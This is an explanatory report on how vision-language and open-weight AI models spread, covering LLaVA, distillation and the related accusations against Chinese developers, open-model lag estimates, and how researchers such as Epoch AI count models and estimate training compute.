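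The 158,000 exchanges would have been expensive to collect from people, so the researchers had GPT-4 write them. Because the version they used accepted only text, they gave it human-written captions and the coordinates of the objects in each picture, and asked it to write as if it could see the scene. For a photograph of travellers beside a car in an underground garage, GPT-4 wrote a question about the challenges they faced and answered that they had to fit all their luggage into the car. The set has 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 exchanges that require reasoning.

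A second round of training, on exchanges written by GPT-4, raised LLaVA's score from 21.5% to 85.1% on 90 questions about 30 photographs. The scores are percentages of the mark given to a text-only GPT-4 that had read a description of each picture. On a harder set of 24 images, LLaVA scored 67.3%, compared with 38.1% for BLIP-2 and 19.1% for OpenFlamingo, two earlier open models. The tests are small, and they probably favour LLaVA's style because GPT-4 both wrote its training data and marked the answers. LLaVA also made basic mistakes, such as reporting strawberry yogurt in a fridge that held strawberries and plain yogurt.

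LLaVA recognised Elon Musk in a photograph although he does not appear in its training data. Liu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training data probably included pictures of him. The connecting layer thus gave the chatbot one of CLIP's more worrying abilities, naming famous people, although LLaVA's developers had not trained it to do so.

### From GPT-4 to Kimi K3

OpenAI showed GPT-4 answering questions about pictures in March 2023, a month before LLaVA appeared, but outsiders could not yet use this feature, so Liu and colleagues had to copy GPT-4's answers from OpenAI's paper to compare them with LLaVA's. Alibaba's Qwen-VL followed in August 2023 with downloadable weights. Like LLaVA, it joined an existing language model to an image encoder, in this case one from OpenCLIP. Google released Gemini in December 2023, having taken the more expensive approach of training the model on text,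 images, audio and video together from the start.

LLaVA's cheaper design has lasted. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats LLaVA as the minimal template for vision-language models, with a small multi-layer network in place of the single matrix. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 with open weights in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model has a component that converts pictures into embeddings for its language model. Its successor, Kimi K3, accepts text, images and video, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* (2026).

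A model can accept pictures without reasoning well about them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test with 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score on this test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Open-weight models were about seven months behind closed ones.

### The LLaMA leak and the releases that followed

LLaVA depended on LLaMA, which Meta announced in February 2023 in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues rate LLaMA as equal to GPT-3. Meta's terms allowed only non-commercial use by approved researchers, but after the model leaked on 4chan, copies spread through file-sharing networks.

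The leak undermined researchers' arrangements for respecting Meta's terms. Vicuna's developers, for example, had published only the differences between their weights and LLaMA's, so that a user needed Meta's file to reconstruct the model. After the leak, anyone could get that file. The leak's contribution to research is harder to judge, because many groups had permission anyway. Liu and colleagues, for instance, thank Meta's team for access. The leak mattered more for hobbyists and companies that Meta would not have approved, and nobody knows how many of them got the model.

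In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 openly, under a licence that let most companies use it commercially. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* calls its 70-billion-parameter version the first open model to come close to the best models available at the time. Since then, far more organisations have obtained capable models through deliberate release than through any known leak.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how close open-weight models came to the frontier. For each model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. He took the scores from the Progress Index, which the AI testing company Artificial Analysis uses to compare models from different years on one scale.

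| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights public | Lag on that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days |

Several companies have changed their minds about releasing model weights. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". By April 2026 Meta was offering its new model, Muse Spark, only through an API, though it reportedly planned to release open versions eventually. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Baidu did the reverse, giving up its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5 and citing DeepSeek as a reason.

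### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first well-known reasoning model, o1, four months earlier. OpenAI kept o1's method secret, but the model's success showed rivals that the approach worked, much as the CLIP and GPT-3 papers had for earlier models.

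Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and makes a speculative guess of 4 × 10^25 for o1. Press reports made the difference sound even larger. t3n's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, for example, compares the roughly $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave for V3, the base model of R1, with OpenAI's spending of billions. DeepSeek's figure covers only the computing for the final training run, not salaries, earlier experiments or chip purchases. Experiments can easily cost more than the final run. Epoch AI found that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing for experiments than for final training.

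DeepSeek's example probably did more to spread models than R1 itself, since several Chinese companies then began to publish weights too. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 tests, finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the time of R1's release.

### How distillation works

DeepSeek also used R1 to improve smaller models by distillation. In the original form of the technique, the developer has the weights of both models, the "teacher" and the "student", and can see the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Training minimises

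Loss = −Σᵥ q(v) × ln p(v)

where q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p(v) is the student's. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02, while the student gives them 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The loss is 0.74, and reducing it teaches the student both the right answer and how plausible the wrong ones are.

A customer with API access usually sees only the teacher's answer, "Canberra". The student's loss is then −ln 0.50 = 0.69, and training pushes up the probability of that one word. For a whole answer, the customer adds up this penalty over its tokens:

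Loss = −Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | question, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

A customer writes many questions, collects another model's answers, usually discards those that fail a check, and trains a model on the rest. This is ordinary fine-tuning, commonly called "distillation", though Epoch AI considers the name inaccurate. LLaVA's second round of training used the same formula on GPT-4's answers.

The amount of data can be small. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1. One pass through them with a student of 32 billion parameters takes

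6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

or about one five-thousandth of the compute for R1. The student must already be a good language model, however. DeepSeek started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, whose pre-training had cost far more.

| Model | Parameters in use per token | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
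| Distilled into Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled into Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled into Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled into Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Scores fall steadily as the student model gets smaller. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests but worse elsewhere, particularly at recalling facts. Imitation alone probably cannot produce the strongest reasoning models, which also learn by trial and error on many practice tasks.

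In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute a poorer developer needs severalfold, but not tenfold. Distillation is the most convincing of the shortcuts Epoch AI examined, because new ideas and copied methods help rich developers about as much as poor ones.

### The accusations and the replies

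In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Early in 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times the amount needed to distil R1. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba.

The US government took up the complaint on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused organisations mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation through proxy accounts. In the same memorandum, he called for companies and the government to share information about it. In July he said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3 and had also acquired advanced Nvidia chips. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he was considering sanctions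 and a trade blacklisting, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*.

There have been few replies. Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese developers reject the claim that their progress came from distillation. DeepSeek gave its most specific answer in 2025, when it told *Nature*'s reviewers of its R1 paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model had been trained on web pages that probably included some AI-written text. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the April memorandum as an escalation of American technology controls "in the name of distillation".

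The administration objects to distillation done covertly, on a large scale and against the model owner's terms, not to the technique itself. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation. The administration also continued to support open weights.

Raschka's dates imply that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 around 9 June 2026. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 about five weeks later, on 16 July. If Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers, it had little time to use them in pre-training but enough for a late round of fine-tuning. This timing fits the view in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* that distillation explains at most a relatively small part of K3's quality, and that Moonshot mainly did well at scaling up known methods.

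The Decoder sees some support for the accusation in K3's weak results on hacking tests. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the newest frontier models in this area, although it does nearly as well on many general tests. A distilled model might show this pattern, but so might one from a company with less computing power to devote to hacking tasks. Anthropic's records of who sent which requests would be better evidence, but outsiders cannot inspect them.

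In October 2026, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and developers of closed models increasingly hide the models' written reasoning from users. If Chinese models fell further behind, that would suggest their developers had relied on distillation. But the United States also tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, so it would be hard to tell which change was responsible.

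### Training the best model and holding last year's

A few developers can train a model at the current frontier, but many more organisations hold one as good as the frontier of a year or so ago. Claims that "only a handful" of organisations have advanced AI and that "anyone" can have it are therefore both defensible, depending on which models are meant.

In February 2026 Interconnects counted four substantive providers of closed models. The table compares models from eight developers by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Epoch AI published these scores in May 2026.

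| Developer | Country | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark | 155.1 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | 150.2 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | China | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 |
| xAI | US | Grok 4 | 147.4 |

The top four developers are fairly close together, which agrees with the count of four. The boundary below them is uncertain because the plausible ranges for Muse Spark (151.5 to 163.7) and Kimi K2.6 (148.4 to 159.3) overlap. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models available in May 2025, scores 147.3. All eight developers had therefore trained a model at least as good as the frontier of a year earlier, though xAI only just qualifies, with a model from July 2025. At least twice as many developers could match the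 previous year's best models as were at the current frontier.

Both figures count developers. The number of holders is much larger because anyone can download Kimi K2.6. By December, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the frontier, so an organisation with enough hardware could hold a model well ahead of the December 2025 frontier without training one.

Many organisations still lack the hardware to run the strongest open models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or the memory of seventy 80-gigabyte GPUs. Compression reduces this considerably, but not enough for the model to run on a desktop computer. Smaller models take longer to match the frontier, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that those that fit on a consumer graphics card did so within a year.

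More developers can also match the leading models of a year earlier, because doing so takes less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 was trained with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just over a quarter of the 2.1 × 10^25 it estimates for GPT-4. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 126 for the first version of GPT-4.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

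Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model, so measuring it on launch day gives the lowest figure. An average over several months is more representative. Other estimates also differ in what they test.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average on a range of tests | About 3 months |
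| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average on a range of tests since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model on a range of tests | 93 days |

*How far behind are open models?* offers one explanation for the range of estimates. It found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions, and by eight to ten months on private tests. Developers can train on public questions, or on very similar ones, and the difference suggests that makers of open models benefit more from this. On an unfamiliar task, an open model's lag is therefore likely to be nearer the upper end of these estimates.

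These estimates all count from the day a closed model was released to the public. Companies often have a stronger model internally by then, so the gap between the best open model and the best model in existence is larger than estimated, by an amount outsiders cannot measure.

Epoch AI reports that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This lag is different from the lag of open models, but people often confuse the two because most of the leading open models are Chinese.

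### The holders in late 2026

| Type of holder | Examples | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US laboratories | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta | Mainly API access and products; smaller open models such as Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss |
| US developers of open-weight models | Amazon (Ergo), Thinking Machines Lab (Inkling 2 Mini) | Weights |
| Chinese developers of open-weight models | Moonshot (Kimi K3.1 Pro), Z.AI (GLM-5.3), DeepSeek | Weights |
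| Chinese developer with a closed flagship | Alibaba (Qwen4-Max) | API access; weights of smaller models such as Qwen 3.8-27B |
| National programmes and universities | ETH Zurich and EPFL in Switzerland (Apertus) | Weights, data and code |
| Organisations that downloaded a model | Unknown | Depends on the holder |

The American lead had widened by the end of the year on at least one measure. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a different scale from the one Raschka used, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. Part of the gap arose because Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do poorly.

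Limited access to advanced chips may put Chinese developers further behind. For years they had rented computing power in other Asian countries, and Zhipu reportedly delayed new models after the United States restricted this in 2026. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, from three to six. Jie Tang, the professor who led Wu Dao and whose team founded Zhipu, had already said the gap might be "actually widening".

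Not all Chinese developers release their models openly. Alibaba, for example, has kept Qwen4-Max closed. Its smaller Qwen 3.8-27B, which people can run on their own machines, scores 20 on the Intelligence Index. Inkling 2 Mini, an American model, has the same score, so users who want a small open model no longer have to choose a Chinese one.

Universities have almost disappeared as independent developers of leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Epoch AI's hand-picked list of notable models. Of the 95 models listed for 2025, companies produced 87, companies and universities together produced 5, a university alone produced 1, and other organisations produced 2. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, together over 40% of the list.

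The United States had 50 models, China 30 and South Korea 5. France, Canada, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. LG took part in four models, so South Korea's third place depends heavily on one company. That ranking is also evidence that the ambitions Naver and LG announced in 2021 lasted beyond the initial publicity.

Universities still take part as partners. Tsinghua is credited on four of the 95 models, and Epoch AI lists it with Z.AI as a developer of GLM-4.6. National programmes, like BLOOM before them, have used public money and public supercomputers. In September 2025 ETH Zurich and EPFL, the two Swiss federal universities, published Apertus, a text model with up to 70 billion parameters. It is much more open than Kimi K3.1 Pro, because outsiders can also study its training data, but it was never near the frontier.

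Non-profits can build capable models with limited means. Stanford HAI reports that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Its developers achieved this mainly by selecting and cleaning their data. Universities can also afford to add a new ability to a model that someone else has paid to train, as LLaVA suggests.

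### Moonshot limits what Kimi can do

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Because the company cannot stop hackers from using weights it has published, it tried to limit the model's hacking ability.

The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company's engineers found material about hacking in two parts of the training process. Some was in the text for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and the final adjustments. The rest was among the practice tasks on which the model learns by trial and error. The engineers removed it from both and kept the general programming material.

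For comparison, Moonshot trained a similar version without these measures. That version scored 90.5% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while the published model scored 81.0%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the published model is still better at hacking than its predecessor. Much of the skill presumably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

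Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A model can meet that standard and still give an inexperienced attacker a great deal of help. Moonshot argues that open models also help organisations check their own software, including old systems that nobody else examines.

A holder with suitable data could still fine-tune the ability back in. An attacker may not need to, since other open-weight models are available. Researchers at Epoch AI gave Z.AI's GLM-5.3 a set of security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

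## How outside researchers count models and what they miss

Most figures for the number of capable models come from lists that outside researchers compile from public information. Jeremie Harris and his colleagues announced an early one, the website AI Tracker, in 2021 to follow the release of very large models and comment on the dangers they might soon pose. They described it as little more than an online spreadsheet.

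Each entry gave the kinds of data a model handled, its parameter count, its training data and, where known, the cost of its compute. The compilers also described what the model could do and what a version two to ten times larger might do. They included some models smaller than GPT-3, such as CLIP, because it worked with images, and GPT-J, a text model, because anyone could download it. They declined to estimate how much money the models might earn, partly because such estimates would encourage companies to build larger models.

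A reader asked the compilers to add the date on which each model finished training. They replied that developers rarely disclosed it and usually had good reason to publish soon afterwards. DeepMind, however, announced Gopher a year after training it, so anyone who counted models of GPT-3's size in mid-2021 missed one that was better than GPT-3. Outsiders learned of the delay only because DeepMind chose to publish the training date.

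In the discussion below the announcement, the writer Gwern argued that outsiders knew much less about the best models than they had a year before. Google was referring to new systems without explaining what they were. LG had published a paper about the technology behind EXAONE that did not mention EXAONE, and it was still unclear what the various Wu Dao models could do. Gwern advised people tracking models to record ranges instead of exact figures. The compilers agreed and called the public numbers lower bounds, possibly very weak ones.

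Gwern was right about the trend among the leading companies, but it is hard to predict what a particular company will publish. He thought OpenAI would probably have held back the larger CLIP models if it had realised how useful they were, but by April 2022 OpenAI had released the largest one.

### From a list to a map of dependencies

*Foundation Model Tracker* (Liao, 2022) set out to follow every model with more than a billion parameters released since the start of 2022. A size limit like this suits text models better than image-text models. CLIP and Google's ALIGN, for example, were both too small to qualify.

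Liao then joined a Stanford group that wanted to record how models depend on one another. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu et al., 2024) describes a public resource, launched in March 2023, that links datasets, models and applications. By 2024 it had 568 entries from 117 organisations: 112 datasets, 359 models and 97 applications.

Stable Diffusion, which depended on both CLIP and LAION-5B, shows why the links are useful. After the discovery of abuse images in LAION-5B, someone with a map of these links could have looked up which models might be affected, which an ordinary list of models would not have shown. Britain's competition regulator and Stanford's annual *AI Index* have both used the resource.

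The map is probably least complete for products. It lists nearly four models for every application, although many companies can build applications on one model. Few of those companies have reason to announce which model they use.

### How Epoch AI searches for models

Epoch AI has made the most systematic public counts. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, looked for every model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's compute. At the prices of late 2023, a training run of that size cost at least several hundred thousand dollars. They searched in four main places:

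- leaderboards, which rank models by test scores, including two for Chinese-language models
- Hugging Face, where they checked models with at least a billion parameters and more than 100 downloads
- news and websites in 15 languages other than English, from Chinese and Hindi to Persian and Hebrew
- announcements from the leading companies

For each language, the researchers chose three to six keywords and read the first 100 results on popular search engines. Chinese searches on Baidu for terms such as "trillion parameter" found many models Epoch AI had not known about. Searches of the academic literature found nothing that the other methods had missed. Only 17 of the models on the final list had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference.

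By the end of March 2024, Rahman and colleagues had confirmed 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Companies alone developed 71 of them, universities alone developed 2, companies and universities together developed 6, and government institutions developed 2. Organisations in the United States accounted for 43 and those in China for 19. A company that trained ten of these models would appear ten times in the figures.

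Another 86 models might have exceeded the line, but their developers had not published enough to tell. These models included well-known systems such as Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora. Rahman and colleagues had already excluded small models, adaptations of other models, and models whose hardware or abilities suggested a smaller training run. Even if every confirmed estimate was correct, the number of announced models above the line could have been anywhere from 81 to 167.

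The 10^23 FLOP threshold also leaves out most of the early spread of image-text models. CLIP, DALL·E, OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 and Stable Diffusion all took less compute to train, and only 5 of the 81 confirmed models combined vision and language. Someone relying on this list would conclude that few organisations had such models before 2023, although anyone could already download several.

### How the count has grown

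| Date | Confirmed above 10^23 FLOP | Possibly above | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 81 | 86 | 167 |
| October 2024 | 127 | 94 | 221 |
| Second half of 2026 | Not given separately | Not given separately | 521 |

The October figures come from Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), which in one place describes all 221 models as having known compute, although compute was unknown for 94. The latest total comes from the documentation of Epoch AI's main database, which had grown to 3,731 models of all sizes. Some of the increase reflects better searching, since researchers also add older models they find.

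Rahman and colleagues write in their summary that 11 models had exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2020, but later in the article they say two. The second figure fits the rest of the article, which names Google's Meena and OpenAI's GPT-3 as that year's models. Two game-playing systems from DeepMind had passed that threshold in 2017, which makes four by the end of 2020, compared with five in the October edition.

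The figure of 11 is probably the total for the end of 2021. The October edition counts 32 models by the end of 2022, and Rahman and colleagues date 21 models to that year, which leaves 11 from earlier years. If so, the summary gives the right number for the wrong year, and a reader who used it would think large models had spread about a year earlier than they did.

### How reliable the individual estimates are

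Epoch AI has a compute figure for 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its main database, or 38%. It records the type of hardware for 32% and the training time for 15%. Epoch AI labels a compute figure "confident" if it should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" if within a factor of 10 and "speculative" if within a factor of 30. A model with even a "confident" estimate of 2 × 10^23 FLOP could therefore fall below the 10^23 FLOP threshold.

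Luminous-extended, a 2022 model from the German company Aleph Alpha, is about as close to the line as a model can be. According to the notes in *Compute-intensive models*, the formula for dense models gives 8.28 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the line. A calculation from its hardware and training time gives 1.21 × 10^23, just above it. Epoch AI combined the two by multiplying them and taking the square root:

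√(8.28 × 10^22 × 1.21 × 10^23) ≈ 1.002 × 10^23 FLOP

The model clears the line by 0.2% and so counts as large.

Epoch AI has also searched for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that carries legal duties in the European Union. It identified 33 and rated the evidence for each. It listed another 22 that it thought were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out.

| Rating | Models | Examples |
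|---|---|---|
| High precision | 9 | Llama 3.1-405B, Grok-3, Nemotron-4 340B |
| Low precision | 14 | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large 2 |
| Speculative | 10 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 3 |

The 33 models come from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had the strongest models, but none of their entries has the best rating, so Epoch AI knows least about how those models were trained.

Some of the high ratings also look generous. ByteDance's Doubao-pro has one, but *Compute-intensive models* labels the same estimate speculative. The parameter count of 500 billion comes from a post on the Chinese website Xueqiu. For the training data, the compilers took a reported 500 terabytes, assumed that ByteDance had used a tenth of it, and converted this to 8.35 trillion tokens. That gives

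6 × (5 × 10^11) × (8.35 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP

If ByteDance used 4% of the data or less, the model falls to the line or below it.

The estimate for GPT-4's training compute is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but the 90% interval is 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, so GPT-4 may not belong on the list either. Other estimates depend on this one. Inflection said it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, too little to qualify. Epoch AI raised the figure to 10^25 because Inflection had reported that much for the model's weaker predecessor.

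### Estimating compute from test scores

When a developer discloses neither the size of a language model nor its training hardware, Epoch AI can still estimate the compute from the model's test scores. The method relies on the tendency of models trained with more compute to score higher. It has three steps:

1. Collect the scores on several tests of models whose compute is known.
2. For each test, fit an S-shaped curve that relates score to compute.
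3. For the unknown model, read off the compute that each of its scores implies, and take the median.

Scores follow an S-shaped curve because they rise slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off as they approach the maximum. A simple curve of this kind is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (log₁₀ C − b)))

where C is the training compute, and a and b are numbers fitted to the test. Solving for the compute gives

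log₁₀ C = b + (1/a) × ln(score / (1 − score))

Suppose a is 2 and b is 24.5 for some test. A score of 75% then implies 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and 80% implies 1.6 × 10^25. The same five-point difference matters much more near the top of the scale, where 90% implies 4.0 × 10^25 and 95% implies 9.4 × 10^25. Estimates for the best models are therefore very sensitive to small changes in score once a test has become too easy.

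Epoch AI checked the method by leaving out models whose compute it knew and estimating that compute from the remaining models. The table gives some of the results. For the last row, it left out the whole Llama 3 family.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate divided by truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
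| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was slightly better than average, at 1.9 times too high, but it would have put the model above 10^25 FLOP when its true compute is below that. The same happened with Llama 3 70B. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro are on the list of 33 because of estimates of this kind, 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP each. If those estimates are too high by the average factor, neither model belongs on the list.

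The method also becomes less accurate over time. Developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates the compute of newer ones. For this reason, Epoch AI did not use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Distillation probably has a similar effect, because a student model can score higher than is typical for its own training compute. Epoch AI also left out reasoning models such as o1, which get part of their score from computing for longer before they answer.

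Image and video generators have no standard tests. Epoch AI judged video models by comparing their output with that of Meta's Movie Gen, which was trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. People preferred the videos from Sora and Google's Veo 2, and their developers had plenty of hardware, so Epoch AI counted both models as above 10^25 FLOP. It found no image generator that seemed likely to reach that threshold.

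The approach is also somewhat circular, since compute is only a stand-in for capability. When Epoch AI infers compute from test scores, it is measuring capability again, with an extra source of error. The scores themselves would be a better guide to which organisations have capable models.

A compute threshold can exclude strong models even when the estimates are right. Epoch AI's estimates for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5 are both below 10^25 FLOP, although Kimi K2.5 is far more capable than GPT-4. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot is among the 12 developers on the list.

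The list stops around the middle of 2025, with models such as Claude Opus 4 and Veo 3, so it omits about a year and a half of releases. The number of models above 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 must be considerably higher than 33. New models above this threshold will also be harder to find as the largest models pull further ahead because, as Epoch AI points out, developers are less likely to document models well behind the frontier.

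### What companies disclose

All these counts would be more accurate if developers published a few basic facts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies disclose, using 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's main model. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 89% of them.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
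| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score out of 100 | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies that submitted their own report | None | 14 | 7 |

The fall from 58 to about 40 is a poor measure of how much more secretive companies had become, because Wan and colleagues rewrote most of the questions for 2025. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new, 36 were altered and 9 stayed the same. They also made several questions stricter. In earlier years, a company could earn a point by stating that its language model was capable of "text generation".

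The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney were added in 2025 and scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the average would have been 49. Fewer companies cooperated, and the researchers had to rely on public information for the six that submitted no report. An AI agent helped them search and found useful material they had missed on an average of 13 questions per company, but it added almost nothing about data and compute.

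Some companies, however, became less open. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its main model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A year later it no longer gave a figure, although its overall score was well above average.

Training compute and training data were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for what goes into a model, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also gave no points to Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI for information about the model itself. The questions in this category cover the model's size and architecture, which Epoch AI needs for its calculations, and whether the developer derived it from another model.

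Publishing weights gives outside researchers limited help. Companies with open-weight models scored higher on average, but two of them, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored only 32 and 26. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, but the formula for training compute also requires the amount of training data, which is not in the file.

The index also has gaps. Apple, Baidu, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined to take part, and Zhipu did not reply. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer. The index does not cover universities or non-profits.

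### Models that nobody announces

Under its inclusion rules, Epoch AI adds a model to its database only if there is reliable documentation that the model exists. A model that a company keeps entirely secret therefore cannot appear, however good the search is. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how many such models they have missed.

In November 2026 Axios reported on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, citing more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside the companies. The models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. If the companies did that, a delay like Gopher's could become permanent.

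Outsiders sometimes learn of an internal model through its results. Daily Sabah reported that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A result like this can indicate that a company has a model capable of original research, but not how large the model is or how much compute its training used.

Secrecy of this kind does not much affect the count of organisations with capable models, since outsiders already know that Anthropic and OpenAI have them. It mainly leads outsiders to underestimate how far ahead the two companies are. Missing an organisation that has never released a model would be a more serious error, because nothing on any list would point to it. Government agencies and trading firms are obvious candidates, since both have money and good reasons to keep their models secret.

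### Products with an unnamed model

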